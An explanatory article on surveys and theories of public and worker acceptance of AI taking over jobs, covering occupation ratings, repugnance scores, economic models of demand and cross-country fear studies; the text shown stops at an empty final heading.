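# Public and worker acceptance of AI replacing human work, by occupation

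## What it means to accept AI doing human work

Acceptance of AI in human work is approval of artificial intelligence doing a task or a job that people now do. Researchers measure it mainly by surveying workers and the general public. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, much of this research has concerned generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. Some 45% of American workers used it for their jobs by May 2026, as Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*

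Views differ sharply between occupations. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked 2,357 American adults to rate samples from a list of 940 occupations. *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that respondents supported automating 30% of occupations with the AI available at the time, and 58% when asked to imagine AI that outperformed people at lower cost. Even then, they opposed automating the work of clergy, childcare workers and therapists. Views also depend on whose work is at stake. *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*, from the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, reports a survey of over 1,500 workers in which 42% called AI a threat to jobs in general but only 24% called it a threat to their own career.

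### Jobs, tasks and what AI does to them

Economists treat a job as a bundle of tasks. The US Department of Labor keeps a database, O\*NET, that lists the tasks of around 800 occupations, and most research on AI and work starts from it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of teaching, where AI can grade homework but cannot manage a classroom. Someone asked whether AI should replace teachers must combine their views on both tasks into one answer.

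AI can also break a job apart and regroup its tasks, because the limits of a job depend on a trade-off between the gains from specialising and the effort of coordinating specialists (*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, 2026). The regrouping looks modest so far. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) reviews evidence that about 8% of Danish chatbot users reported entirely new tasks, as did 17% of those whose employers promoted AI. It also cites an experiment in which Microsoft's Copilot assistant cut the time workers spent on email without changing the mix of their tasks.

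Automation means that AI does a task in place of a person. Augmentation means that AI helps a person who still does the task. The public supports augmentation much more than automation. Friis and Riley's respondents would automate 30% of occupations, whereas 94–96% endorsed AI as a tool that supports human work, according to Poznań University of Economics and Business' *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?* If a pollster asks about "AI in medicine" without specifying automation or augmentation, the result will depend largely on what respondents picture.

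The border between automation and augmentation is blurry in practice. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, define a five-level Human Agency Scale. At H1 the AI handles the task alone, at H3 human and AI are equal partners, and at H5 the AI cannot function without continuous human involvement. They count H1 and H2 as automation and the rest as augmentation. Anthropic (2026) sorts real conversations by a cruder rule. It counts a conversation as automated if the user asks for a finished result with little further input ("translate this document") or only sends the result back for changes. Anthropic reports that 45% of conversations on its Claude.ai service in November 2025 were automated and 52% augmented. If a translator has Claude draft a manual and then revises it elsewhere for an afternoon, her conversation would count as automated. The drafting is automated,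 but she still has a job, with a different mix of tasks.

Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up, whether or not anyone uses it. Researchers usually score it task by task. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) counts a task as exposed if AI tools could halve the time it takes at equal quality. It automatically counts tasks that need substantial in-person contact, physical handling, inspection or hands-on care as unexposed. Occupations with a lot of on-site work therefore get low exposure scores because of the scoring rule, so a low score is not independent evidence that clients want a human there.

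People use AI for far fewer work tasks than it could speed up. Anthropic calculates that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, could in theory speed up 94% of the tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, while the work that people bring to its model Claude covers 33%. Authorising drug refills, for example, counts as fully exposed to AI, but the company has never seen Claude do it. Legal limits, special software and the need for a human check can all hold back use.

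That comparison rests on one company's product. Bick and colleagues instead showed workers the ten most important tasks of their occupation and asked which ones they did, and which of those they used generative AI for. Exposure scores predicted between 5% and 53% of the variation in use across occupations, depending on the score. Clerical workers used AI less than their exposure would suggest; only 7.6% of receptionists and information clerks used it at all. No task had a rate of use above 70%, so people doing nearly the same work often differ in whether they use AI. Heavy use does not by itself imply job losses. *The Capability Ladder*, a 2026 paper on workforce training, uses "displacement" to mean a net fall in the demand for labour after AI's substitution and productivity effects have both occurred, and warns against inferring it from exposure.

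As of late 2026, public AI models are improving rapidly at tasks that matter for AI research, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report from the testing organisation METR. Progress is strongest where a computer can check the result, as in coding, and weaker where the work takes judgement. For example, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations they reviewed useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two leading models scored 65% on average on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do in their jobs, from graphic design to planning research. Surveys from 2024 measured opinion about much weaker systems.

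### Approval, expectation and choice

Acceptance is about whether a person thinks AI should be allowed to do a given kind of work. Expectation is a person's belief about whether AI will take over a task or job. Choice is what someone does, or would do, when AI is on offer, such as handing over their own task or using an AI service. Headlines tend to merge these three questions, though people often answer them differently.

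People can expect AI to do a job without being very willing to accept it, as a study of legal work shows. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), legal evaluators judged documents labelled as written by a human or by an AI. They had reservations about the language and legal quality of those labelled as AI-written. Yet 93% of them thought that full automation of such documents was possible, so a question about the future alone would have missed their reservations.

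News reports on surveys blur further distinctions. Allwork.Space's *Americans Support AI Taking 30% Of Jobs, According to New Study* (2026) covers the Friis and Riley survey, in which the 30% refers to occupations. Occupations differ enormously in size, so 30% of occupations could be a much larger or smaller share of jobs. Axios' *Most lower-wage workers think AI threatens their jobs* (2026) reports that 52% of workers earning under $50,000 were "fearful or unclear" about how AI could affect their jobs, but workers who were unclear did not say that AI was a threat.

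Survey questions also differ in whose job they concern. An own-job question concerns the respondent's own tasks, job or career, while a general question concerns other people, jobs in the country or workers as a whole. Some questions fall between the two. Konduparty reported that in a Reuters/Ipsos poll of June 2026, 53% of Americans worried that AI could put them or another member of their household out of work. In the EIG survey, 24% saw a threat to their own career. Both figures can be right, because a household may contain several jobs and people need less conviction to worry about something than to call it a threat.

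Choice can also be either stated (what people say they would accept) or observed (what they do when AI is offered). Shao and colleagues compared the two. They asked workers how much they wanted AI to do particular tasks for them, and found that the ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of conversations on Claude.ai in the winter of 2024–25. They think this is because early adopters and certain kinds of job dominate the usage data, which seems at least as likely as people not doing what they say. Chatbots of that period may also have been no use for the tasks in question.

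Another weakness of usage records is that the analyst sees the text of a conversation but usually doesn't know the user's occupation. Bick and colleagues point out that more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations in one dataset are labeled as editing written material, though only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that list this task. According to Anthropic, 42% of the Claude conversations that produce a translation are for work and 44% are personal. Many of these users would never have hired a translator. Usage records also don't distinguish workers who choose to use AI from those whose employers require it.

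### One translator, three questionnaires

Judith, an invented American translator, works for an agency. She translates German manuals and contracts into English, and occasionally a novel. Her field is a plausible one to worry about, since eWeek's *New Poll Finds 7 in 10 Americans Fear AI Job Loss* reports that a Microsoft study found translation already overlaps heavily with what generative AI does.

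Three surveys asked for different kinds of answers. *Views about ChatGPT* (Yamamura and Ohtake, 2024) used a five-point approval scale with an online sample in Japan in February 2024. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) asked American workers for a percentage chance. EIG offered a choice between threat, opportunity and a neutral option.

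| Question | Judith's answer | Answers in the real survey | How Judith looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letting AI create "typical" documents, from 1 to 5, where 5 is most positive (Yamamura and Ohtake) | 4 | Mean 3.56 | Accepting |
| Chance of losing your job to generative AI within two years (Hartley and colleagues) | 40% | Mean 20% | Fearful |
| AI and your own career (EIG) | Neutral | Neutral 38%, opportunity 31%, threat 24% | Neutral |
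| AI and American workers (EIG) | Threat | Threat 42%, opportunity 28%, neutral 24% | Worried for others |

Judith's views are consistent. She would be glad to be rid of the manuals, thinks the agency may well let her go, and believes more interesting work would make up for the risk. She also doubts that most people will be as lucky.

Answers on the approval scale depend heavily on the conditions in the question. Mean approval of AI producing typical documents fell from 3.56 to 3.35 when Yamamura and Ohtake added "instead of yourself", and to 2.48 when the item described misinformation getting into the documents. Doubt about quality thus moved the answers about five times as far as mentioning the respondent, which hints at a performance objection (the AI does the job worse) more than a principle objection (a person should do it however good the AI is). The type of document also mattered,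 with "intelligent" documents averaging 3.08. Shao and colleagues asked workers to suppose that the AI can do the task completely, which removes the issue of quality, so their results aren't directly comparable with answers about AI as people know it.

The mean of 20% in Hartley and colleagues is misleading because a minority of workers with very high answers pulled it up. Among those who did not use AI at work, 53% put their chance of losing their job to AI below 5%, as did 40% of those who used it. A 20% chance over two years is roughly 11% a year, which is surprisingly high given that in 2024 American workers gave the New York Federal Reserve an average of 13% for losing their job within a year for any reason. Either fear rose steeply between the two surveys, or people give higher numbers when a question names a single cause. The second explanation deserves some weight, because Hartley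 and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of AI on layoffs or vacancies.

EIG's question combines more issues in one answer than the others do. Its neutral option, "probably evens out to neutral or no impact", covers both people who expect nothing to happen and people like Judith, who expect upheaval whose good and bad effects balance. The career version also combines opportunities and job satisfaction, though one can improve while the other worsens. None of the options lets Judith say whether she approves.

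We might also judge Judith's acceptance of AI by what she does at work. But if the agency cuts its rates and she starts running every contract through Claude to keep up, her use of AI is very little evidence of whether she thinks it should be doing the work.

### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have approached acceptance in several ways, and each kind of study can establish something different:

- Public ratings of whole occupations show where people draw the line between one job and another, though the raters mostly know those jobs from outside.
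- Surveys of workers about their own tasks show which parts of a job they would give up.
- Polls with both own-job and general questions measure the gap between the two in a population, without explaining it.
- Experiments that vary the wording or the person in question at random can show what causes such a gap.
- Surveys and interviews within one profession bring out who disagrees and the reasons they give, often from small samples.
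- Studies of patients, customers and other clients test whether they really prefer a human, which professionals may only assume.
- Usage records and workplace trials show what people do once AI is available, and leave open whether they had much say in it.

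## Theories of why people accept or refuse replacement

Most explanations of why people accept or refuse AI in a job come from economics and psychology, and many are older than generative AI. They also concern different groups, so a theory about workers' fears for their pay may explain little about the views of clients, or of voters who will never do the job or pay for it.

### Self-interest and the demand for the work

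The simplest explanation is that workers accept AI if they expect to gain from it. Suppose ten advisers at a consultancy each work 40 hours a week and serve 100 clients between them, so each client gets four hours. AI then takes over 15 of each adviser's weekly hours. Each client now needs only two and a half hours of an adviser's time, so one adviser can serve 16 clients. If the firm still has 100 clients, it needs only 6.25 advisers, but if it grows to 160, it needs all ten. Advisers therefore have a selfish reason to accept the AI if they expect the firm to gain clients, and to refuse it if they don't.

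Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, gives the general rule. Let A be output per worker, w the wage and p the price. Competition pushes the price down to p = w/A, customers buy a quantity D(p), and the industry needs L = D(p)/A workers. A 1% rise in A then changes employment by about (ε − 1)%, where ε is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Employment grows if ε is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. For the advisers, A rises by a factor of 1.6 and the price of advice falls by 37.5%, which gives these results if the elasticity stays constant:

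| Elasticity of demand | Clients | Advisers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 6.25 |
| 0.5 | 126 | 7.9 |
| 1 | 160 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 202 | 12.6 |

The fall in price matters a lot. If the firm leaves its fees unchanged and keeps the savings, cheaper production brings in no new clients, and nearly four of the ten advisers are surplus.

Elasticity can also change over time. In the nineteenth century, output per worker in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the mills hired more workers. Production jobs in the industry later fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, which Bessen attributes mostly to technology and changing demand, and partly to trade. He argues that demand is elastic while many uses of a product are still too expensive, and becomes inelastic once people have met most of their needs, as they eventually did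 with cloth. If workers follow their self-interest, they should therefore accept AI more readily in professions that many people can't afford to consult, probably including law and therapy, than in payroll, where employers already buy all they need. But few workers know how elastic demand for their work is, so their acceptance would depend on a guess.

Bessen's model treats all of an adviser's hours as alike. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, from the economics newsletter aleximas, uses a model by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb in which the value of the work is the product of the quality of each task, so doing one task badly can reduce the value of the rest. When AI takes over a task, the worker spends the freed hours on the others. If an adviser who spends ten hours on each of four equally important tasks hands one to AI, the other three get 13.3 hours each. Assuming that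 quality rises in proportion to time, the value of her work goes up if the AI does its task more than about 42% as well as she did (three-quarters cubed). That assumption is generous, since a third more time rarely makes work a third better, but the example shows how even mediocre AI could raise the value of a worker's work.

The benefit disappears when AI can do every task. A reader commenting on the aleximas post points out that workers in such jobs would become increasingly valuable, then suddenly lose that value. If so, self-interested acceptance could peak shortly before the job disappears.

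### Performance, principle and the value of a human

Clients weigh up different things. Let q be the quality of a service and p its price, with h for the human and a for the AI, and let m be the extra value that a client places on dealing with a human. If we measure all of them in dollars, the client picks the human if

q_h + m − p_h > q_a − p_a.

Suppose a client values a human adviser's plan at $500 and an AI's plan at $300. The human charges $300, the AI costs $50, and she would pay an extra $100 to deal with a person. She stays with the human, who leaves her $300 better off, compared with $250 for the AI. She would switch if the AI's plan became worth more than $350 to her. Another client who values the plans the same way but places no value on dealing with a person would already choose the AI, because the human would leave him only $200 better off.

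A performance objection comes from a low q_a, the quality of the AI's work, and fades as q_a rises. The client's preference for a human, m, stays the same, but a good enough or cheap enough AI can outweigh it. A client has a principle objection in the full sense only if m is too large for any improvement or discount to offset. In some services quality also has a ceiling, because a tax return can't be better than correct. Once the human and the AI both reach that ceiling, the client keeps the human if m exceeds the difference in price. A modest preference for people might then be enough to save a cheap human service but not an expensive one.

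Better AI should therefore make clients more accepting of replacement. Out of self-interest, workers in the occupation should become less accepting, unless demand grows fast enough to keep them busy. A survey of the general public includes both groups, although any one occupation has far more potential clients than workers.

The rule depends on the quality that clients perceive, which may differ from the actual quality. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five experiments in which people bet money on forecasts by either a statistical model or a human, usually themselves. Humans made 15–29% more error than the model when predicting MBA students' success from their applications, and 90–97% more in a task about air travel. Participants who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. In three of the four studies that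 compared these groups, this held even for people who had seen the model beat the human. Seeing the human's larger errors lowered confidence in the human much less. So experience of AI could reduce acceptance, at least at first, even when the AI is better. These were simple models that forecast one number, and the effect may well be different for chatbots.

The same experiments offer weak evidence of m. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human, though neither bet cost more. But they rated their confidence on a coarse five-point scale, and many were betting on themselves.

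Later research has found that people sometimes prefer AI. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes how Jackson Lu, Xin Qin and colleagues reviewed 163 studies, which covered over 82,000 reactions in 93 situations. People preferred AI only if it seemed more capable than humans and the task did not seem to need personal treatment. They tended to favour it for detecting fraud and to resist it in therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis. Coders scored the situations on both criteria, according to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*. The review is therefore better evidence of which tasks people resist handing to AI than of why they resist.

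Much of people's desire for personal treatment could reflect doubts about AI's performance rather than an objection in principle. Lu attributes it to a feeling that AI can't grasp their particular situation. An AI doctor that had read all of a patient's records and remembered every conversation might change that patient's mind. If so, the objection would fade as q_a rises.

Researchers can try to remove doubts about performance by asking people to imagine a perfect machine. In *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025) showed participants a picture of a woman who worked in a health shop, and told some of them that the woman was a robot that could do everything human employees can do at work. Participants rated the robot's service at 5.27 and the human's at 6.83 on a scale from 0 to 10. A larger study found a smaller gap, 5.67 against 6.44.

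This gap looks like an objection in principle, but participants also denied the robot some human abilities, rating it 1.72 for qualities such as consciousness and empathy, against 7.01 for the human. Once De Freitas and colleagues accounted for these ratings and for beliefs about biology, they found no significant difference in how people rated the service. Participants who denied the robot empathy and thought good service requires it had not accepted that the robot was as good as a person. The same problem affects any survey that asks about AI better than today's, because some apparent objections in principle may come from people who don't believe the AI would be as good as the survey says.

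### Repugnance

Some people object to transactions in which they have no part. Roth (2007), in *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets*, shows that this aversion can restrict or prevent trade between willing buyers and sellers. In 1998, Californians voted 60 to 40 to ban the sale of horsemeat for people to eat, though selling it as pet food apparently remained legal. Many voters found it repugnant that anyone should eat a horse, and the ban did not concern food safety or the treatment of the animals. Friis and Riley's occupation survey prompted Roth to raise the question of repugnance toward AI in a blog post, *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026).

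Under the choice rule, a client with an m of zero might happily choose an AI therapist while her neighbours want the law to forbid it. Asking whether AI should be allowed to do a job measures the neighbours' view, but asking people what they would choose for themselves mostly does not, so the two questions could give quite different results for the same occupation.

Repugnance can fade without any improvement in quality. Lending money at interest was once widely considered repugnant but mostly no longer is, and life insurance seemed indecent to many people in the early 1800s. If approval of AI clergy rose over the next decade, either better AI or changing taste could explain it. Repugnance is also hard to predict, as Roth points out. Many places ban dwarf tossing, while wife carrying, in which men race with women on their backs, has a world championship. The idea explains why people might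 reject AI in some occupations, but it is little help in predicting which ones.

### Professional identity

A job can also be a source of self-worth. Someone who has spent years learning to do something difficult may feel diminished when a machine does it just as well, even if her income is safe. On this view, professionals would resist AI most in the tasks they trained longest for, and would gladly give up paperwork.

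Occupational identity and self-interest can predict opposite reactions to AI. If a profession has many unserved clients, AI that took over its most skilled work could lead to more jobs, so self-interest predicts acceptance while identity predicts refusal, especially from the best practitioners. In a dull job with little prospect of growth, identity predicts acceptance because workers have no pride to lose, but self-interest predicts refusal because they badly need the wage.

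The evidence for identity threat itself is rather indirect. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to bet on an algorithm's forecasts over another participant's than over their own. They suggest that people whom an algorithm threatens to replace may be more averse to it. But the comparison is between two separate experiments, and overconfidence in one's own forecasts would explain the difference equally well.

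Workers may also worry about what others think of them. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 American remote workers to sort images with the help of AI recommendations. An evaluator's feedback could win them a longer contract. When the evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI, workers followed its recommendations less often and did worse work. This is good evidence that workers care about their image, but the experiment could not detect a threat to self-worth that should also be present when nobody is watching. Because a contract was at stake, workers may also have hidden their use of AI out of self-interest. Experiments on whether people would rather lose their job to a robot or to another person come closer to testing self-worth.

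### Services whose quality the client cannot check

Clients often cannot tell whether a service was good, even after receiving it. Someone who follows a doctor's advice and recovers might have recovered anyway. Economists call such services credence goods, a term that Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced in 1973. Clients who can't observe quality have to rely instead on safeguards such as a licence, a reputation or the prospect of suing.

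People can sensibly choose the worse performer if its mistakes are better compensated. Suppose a human adviser makes a $50,000 mistake in 2% of cases and an AI does so in 1%. The human's insurer repays 80% of the loss, but nobody compensates the client for the AI's mistakes. The client's expected loss is $200 with the human and $500 with the AI, so the AI would need an error rate below 0.4% to be the safer choice. If the AI's maker offered the same cover as the human's insurer, the expected loss with the AI would fall to $100, and the client would no longer have this reason to refuse it, even though the technology was the same. This objection is neither purely about performance nor about principle, and a survey with questions only about better AI will probably misclassify it.

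Algorithm aversion suggests that it should be relatively easy to introduce AI into services whose quality clients can't readily judge, because clients lose confidence in algorithms when they see them err, and here they rarely see the errors. The credence-goods account mostly suggests the opposite, since clients can't see AI improve either and will stay with whoever they already trust. But it can also favour AI. A mechanic who both decides which repairs a car needs and gets paid for them has a reason to recommend too many, and customers who suspect this may prefer an AI that doesn't profit from the repairs. They may also use AI to check on the mechanic, which makes his work easier to judge.

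### Tasks that need a person on site

Another explanation is that some work has to happen in a particular place. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) builds on Moravec's paradox, the observation that AI is weak at some things people find easy. One proposed reason is that abilities humans evolved late, such as mathematics, seem hard to us but may be easier to automate than older ones. The index ranks management and technical occupations as most exposed, which suggests that field workers should feel safer than desk workers.

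But field work protects tasks more than jobs. Suppose an adviser spends four hours a week on each client, one of which has to be a visit in person, and AI takes over the other three. Serving 100 clients would then take 100 hours a week instead of 400, or two and a half full-time advisers instead of ten. The advisers would be right to think that the firm will always need someone to make visits, but three-quarters of them would be out of work if demand stayed the same.

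The number of tasks in a job also matters. According to aleximas, a firm gains much more from automating a job's last remaining task than from automating one of twenty, because only then can it save the whole wage. Aleximas therefore considers lorry drivers and warehouse workers to be in more danger than their low exposure scores suggest, and management consultants to be in less danger than theirs suggest. Aurora Innovation and Kodiak Robotics already run autonomous lorries on some routes. The two theories make opposite predictions about physical jobs with few tasks.

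Both theories mainly explain whether people expect AI to replace a job, rather than whether they would accept it. A roofer may be sure that AI won't take her job and have no objection if it did. If people object to AI because it can't be on site, they are objecting to its performance, and that objection should fade as robots improve.

### Oneself and society

People may also judge AI by what they think it will do to their country, which political scientists call a sociotropic judgement. In *Support for Free Trade*, Mansfield and Mutz (2009) used two national surveys of Americans to test whether opinions on trade follow from a person's skills or industry, as standard economic models imply. They found little support for this, and beliefs about how trade affects the American economy as a whole predicted opinions much better. The usual explanation is that people find it hard to connect their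 own finances with public policy, not that they are especially altruistic. Even losing a job affects political preferences far less than believing that unemployment is getting worse nationally.

If AI resembles trade, people's answers to general questions about accepting it should depend little on their occupation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found no occupational differences in support for regulating AI across seven countries. This fits, but it is weak evidence about replacement because people want AI regulated for many reasons besides jobs. In an experiment with 1,041 working-age British adults, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had some participants use generative AI. Those who used it felt no more at risk themselves and liked the technology more, yet they became more supportive of progressive social policy. The researchers conclude that concern for society outweighed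 self-interest. The result also means that someone can welcome AI and want protection for the people it harms.

Self-interest and sociotropic judgement predict opposite answers from some people. A plumber who feels secure in his job but expects mass unemployment has a selfish reason to accept AI in other jobs, since it would make services cheaper, and a sociotropic reason to refuse it. A translator who expects to lose her job but believes that AI will make the country richer has a selfish reason to refuse it and a sociotropic reason to accept it. Heinrich and Witko argue in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence* that both motives probably shape opinion.

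People also tend to think their own jobs are safer than other people's. *The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2022) found that a majority in the United States and Germany saw automation and digital technology as a major threat to overall employment, but only a quarter worried about their own prospects. A common explanation is optimistic bias. In *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980), 258 college students compared their chances of experiencing 42 events with their classmates' chances. On the whole, they thought they were more likely than average to experience the good events and less likely to experience the bad ones.

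Most workers can rate their own jobs as safer from AI than average without being biased. *Unrealistic optimism about future life events: A cautionary note* (2011) shows that unbiased answers can produce this pattern for purely statistical reasons. Uneven risk can also produce it. If one worker in ten has a 90% chance of losing her job to AI and the others have a 2% chance, the average is about 11%, so nine in ten are right to think they are safer than average. They may also be right that AI seriously threatens jobs in general.

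People's optimism about an event may depend on how common it is. Kruger's *Egocentrism and Focalism in Unrealistic Optimism and Pessimism* found that people focus on their own chances and give too little thought to everyone else's. They therefore think they are less likely than average to experience rare events and more likely to experience common ones. If losing a job to AI became common, workers should start to rate their own risk as higher than other people's, reversing the gap in the polls.

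## How the public rates whole occupations

Friis and Riley's survey, published in October 2025, is the broadest evidence on which occupations the American public would hand to AI. Its 2,357 respondents matched census quotas, and each rated ten occupations picked at random from a list of 940, for a total of 23,570 ratings. *Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026) describes the procedure. Respondents read an occupation's official title and description from O\*NET, then said whether, given its current capabilities, AI should assist workers with the job's core tasks, and whether it should take those tasks over completely. Afterward, they rated their support again for an imagined AI that was better and cheaper than people.

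An occupation counts as supported if most of the people who rated it favoured automating it. This was true of 30% of occupations for current AI and 58% for the better, cheaper AI. An occupation with 52% in favour counts the same as one with 95%.

The 94–96% figure for support of augmentation may also be a percentage of occupations, although Poznań University of Economics and Business reports it as a percentage of respondents.

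Friis and Riley measured objections in principle separately, with seven statements expressing the view that using AI in a job is inherently wrong however well it performs. One was "No matter how advanced AI becomes, this job should remain off-limits to machines". Another was that the respondent would feel betrayed to learn that AI was doing the job. This is a weaker test of principle, because someone might feel betrayed only by the secrecy. They averaged the answers into a repugnance score from 1 to 7 for each occupation. They call AI in an occupation morally repugnant if the score's 95% confidence interval lies entirely above the neutral midpoint of 4, permissible if it lies entirely below, and ambivalent otherwise. About 12% of occupations fell into the repugnant category.

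*Are some applications of AI repugnant?* lists the extremes:

| Highest repugnance | Score | Lowest repugnance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | File clerks | 2.17 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Administrative law judges and hearing officers | 5.62 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
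| Athletes and sports competitors | 5.52 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |

Long training evidently does not make the public more opposed to AI in an occupation, since biostatisticians draw about as little objection as switchboard operators. Athletes may be the clearest case of an objection on principle, because machines can already outrun any sprinter, but few people want to watch one in an Olympic final.

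Friis and Riley conclude that for most occupations, resistance comes from doubts about performance and will fade as AI improves, but their figures support a weaker claim. With current AI, 70% of occupations lacked majority support for automation. With the better, cheaper AI, 42% still did, or three in five of the original group. Since only 12% of all occupations count as repugnant, at least 30% had neither majority support nor a clear moral objection. Support may have risen in many of these without reaching half. But some respondents may have been thinking of the people who would lose their jobs, a concern that is neither a doubt about performance nor quite what the repugnance scale measures.

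The Harvard Business School AI Institute also describes how acceptance compares with what AI can do. Cashiers and conveyor operators fall in "latent zones", where the public is ready for automation before the technology is. School psychologists and fraud examiners fall in "moral friction zones", where AI is capable but people object. The placement of fraud examiners is surprising, because Lu, Qin and colleagues' review found that people tended to favour AI for detecting fraud. Perhaps people are happy for software to flag a suspicious payment but want a human to investigate and accuse someone. A rating of the whole occupation can't separate these tasks. Downes and colleagues asked academics and communications professionals which tasks they use generative AI for, and found that they accept it for some parts of their own jobs but not others. One academic would let it suggest key points for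 a lecture but not write the lecture.

The occupations that the public resists automating tend to pay more and to employ disproportionately White and female workers. Friis and Riley infer that public resistance could entrench economic and racial inequality while partly reducing inequality between the sexes. This would require public opinion to protect jobs, either through laws or through customers who refuse the AI. Such protection is plausible for therapists but much less so for office jobs that customers never see. The pattern also has clear exceptions, such as childcare, which the public resists automating even though it pays badly.

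### What 25 ratings per occupation can show

The survey had about 25 ratings for each occupation, which is enough for a rough picture of the labour market but too few for confident statements about a single job. If 40% of Americans favoured automating an occupation, a random sample of 25 Americans would still show a majority in favour about 15% of the time. If 45% favoured it, that would happen 31% of the time. With samples this small, the difference of 0.05 on a seven-point scale between clergy and childcare workers is too small to interpret.

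Small samples also distort the totals, because occupations with support near 50% can be misclassified in either direction. These errors tend to pull both totals towards 50%. The true share of occupations with majority support is therefore probably a little below 30% for current AI and a little above 58% for the better AI, so the real increase could be larger than reported. Friis and Riley's confidence intervals (27–33% and 55–62%) don't correct for this.

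The 12% figure is less robust because it depends on the number of raters. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, the confidence interval with 25 raters extends about 0.6 on either side of the average, so an occupation needs an average of roughly 4.6 to count as repugnant. With 100 raters, an average of 4.3 would be enough, so more occupations would count as repugnant even if opinions stayed the same.

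Friis and Riley call these occupations "categorically off-limits", which is also too strong for some of them. Clergy averaged 5.91, which is possible only if at least 64% of raters scored above neutral, so most people do object to AI clergy. For an occupation that averaged 4.6, the share of objectors could in theory be as low as 20%.

Almost none of the respondents were rating their own occupation. If about 60% of them had jobs, around 1,400 workers each saw ten of the 940 occupations, and only about 15 would be expected to have seen their own. The rest answered as customers or bystanders. Parents and churchgoers know what they want from a childcare worker or a priest, but hardly anyone has been a customer of a transportation planner, and most raters probably knew little about that job beyond the description they were given. We would expect the jump to 58% if customers answered out of self-interest,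 but workers rating their own tasks might not show the same jump.

The imagined AI both improved quality and cut costs, so the jump could come from either. The question did not specify whether customers or employers would keep the savings. Because the same people answered both versions, one after the other, some may have taken the second as a hint that their answer should change. Showing each version to a different half of the sample would have avoided this.

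### Fear of AI in six occupations

People in other countries may react differently from Americans to AI in an occupation. For *Fears about Artificial Intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application*, Dong, Conway and colleagues (2026) asked 500 people in each country to rate from 0 to 100 how afraid they were of AI doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists.

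AI judges were the most or second-most feared in all 20 countries, and AI journalists were the least or second-least feared in 17. Average fear was above 64 in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, and below 53 in Turkey, Japan and China. People in some countries give extreme answers more readily than people in others, so the order of occupations within a country is better evidence than the gaps between countries. Dong and colleagues found no significant correlation between fear in any of the six occupations and any of the national characteristics they tested, including GDP and religiosity.

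The result for judges agrees with the American repugnance scores, but the result for religious workers doesn't. Clergy top Friis and Riley's list, yet Dong and colleagues could not distinguish fear of AI religious workers from fear of AI journalists after allowing for the traits people expect in each job. The mix of countries may explain part of this difference, but fear and disapproval are also separate reactions. People can object to an AI priest as morally wrong without fearing it, since it can't send anyone to prison or miss a tumour, as an AI judge or doctor could.

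Dong and colleagues wanted to predict fear from the match between a job and a machine. Respondents rated how far someone in each occupation should have eight traits (warm, sincere, tolerant, fair, competent, determined, intelligent and imaginative), and how far AI could have them at its full potential. For person i and occupation j,

Match_ij = the number of traits k for which P_ik ≥ R_ijk,

where P is AI's potential and R is the requirement, both from 0 to 100. If a respondent wants a judge to reach 95 for fairness and 60 for warmth, and thinks AI could reach 80 and 65, then AI matches on warmth and fails on fairness. The count runs from 0 to 8 and treats a near miss the same as a hopeless one.

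Each additional match was associated with about one point less fear, so a respondent who thought AI met all eight requirements would be only about eight points less afraid than one who thought it met none. The match explained 0.4% of the variation in fear among individuals. Across 120 averages, one for each occupation in each country, it explained 40%, or 15% after adjusting for some occupations being more feared everywhere. It can explain much more of the variation in averages because averaging 500 people's answers cancels out most individual differences. The model helps somewhat in predicting whether Brazilians on average fear AI doctors more than AI managers, but hardly helps predict which individual Brazilians do. It also underestimated fear of AI judges, and in China, Japan and Turkey more matches were associated with more fear.

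Ratings of AI's potential did not predict fear, either between individuals or between countries. With requirements and matches held constant, people who rated AI's potential more highly were slightly more afraid, so better AI may not win people over.

Respondents were asked about their fears but not their hopes, which probably raised the numbers. Dong and colleagues also chose occupations they expected to be controversial, so we can't infer much from the results about less controversial ones, such as file clerk.

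### Why some uses seem wrong

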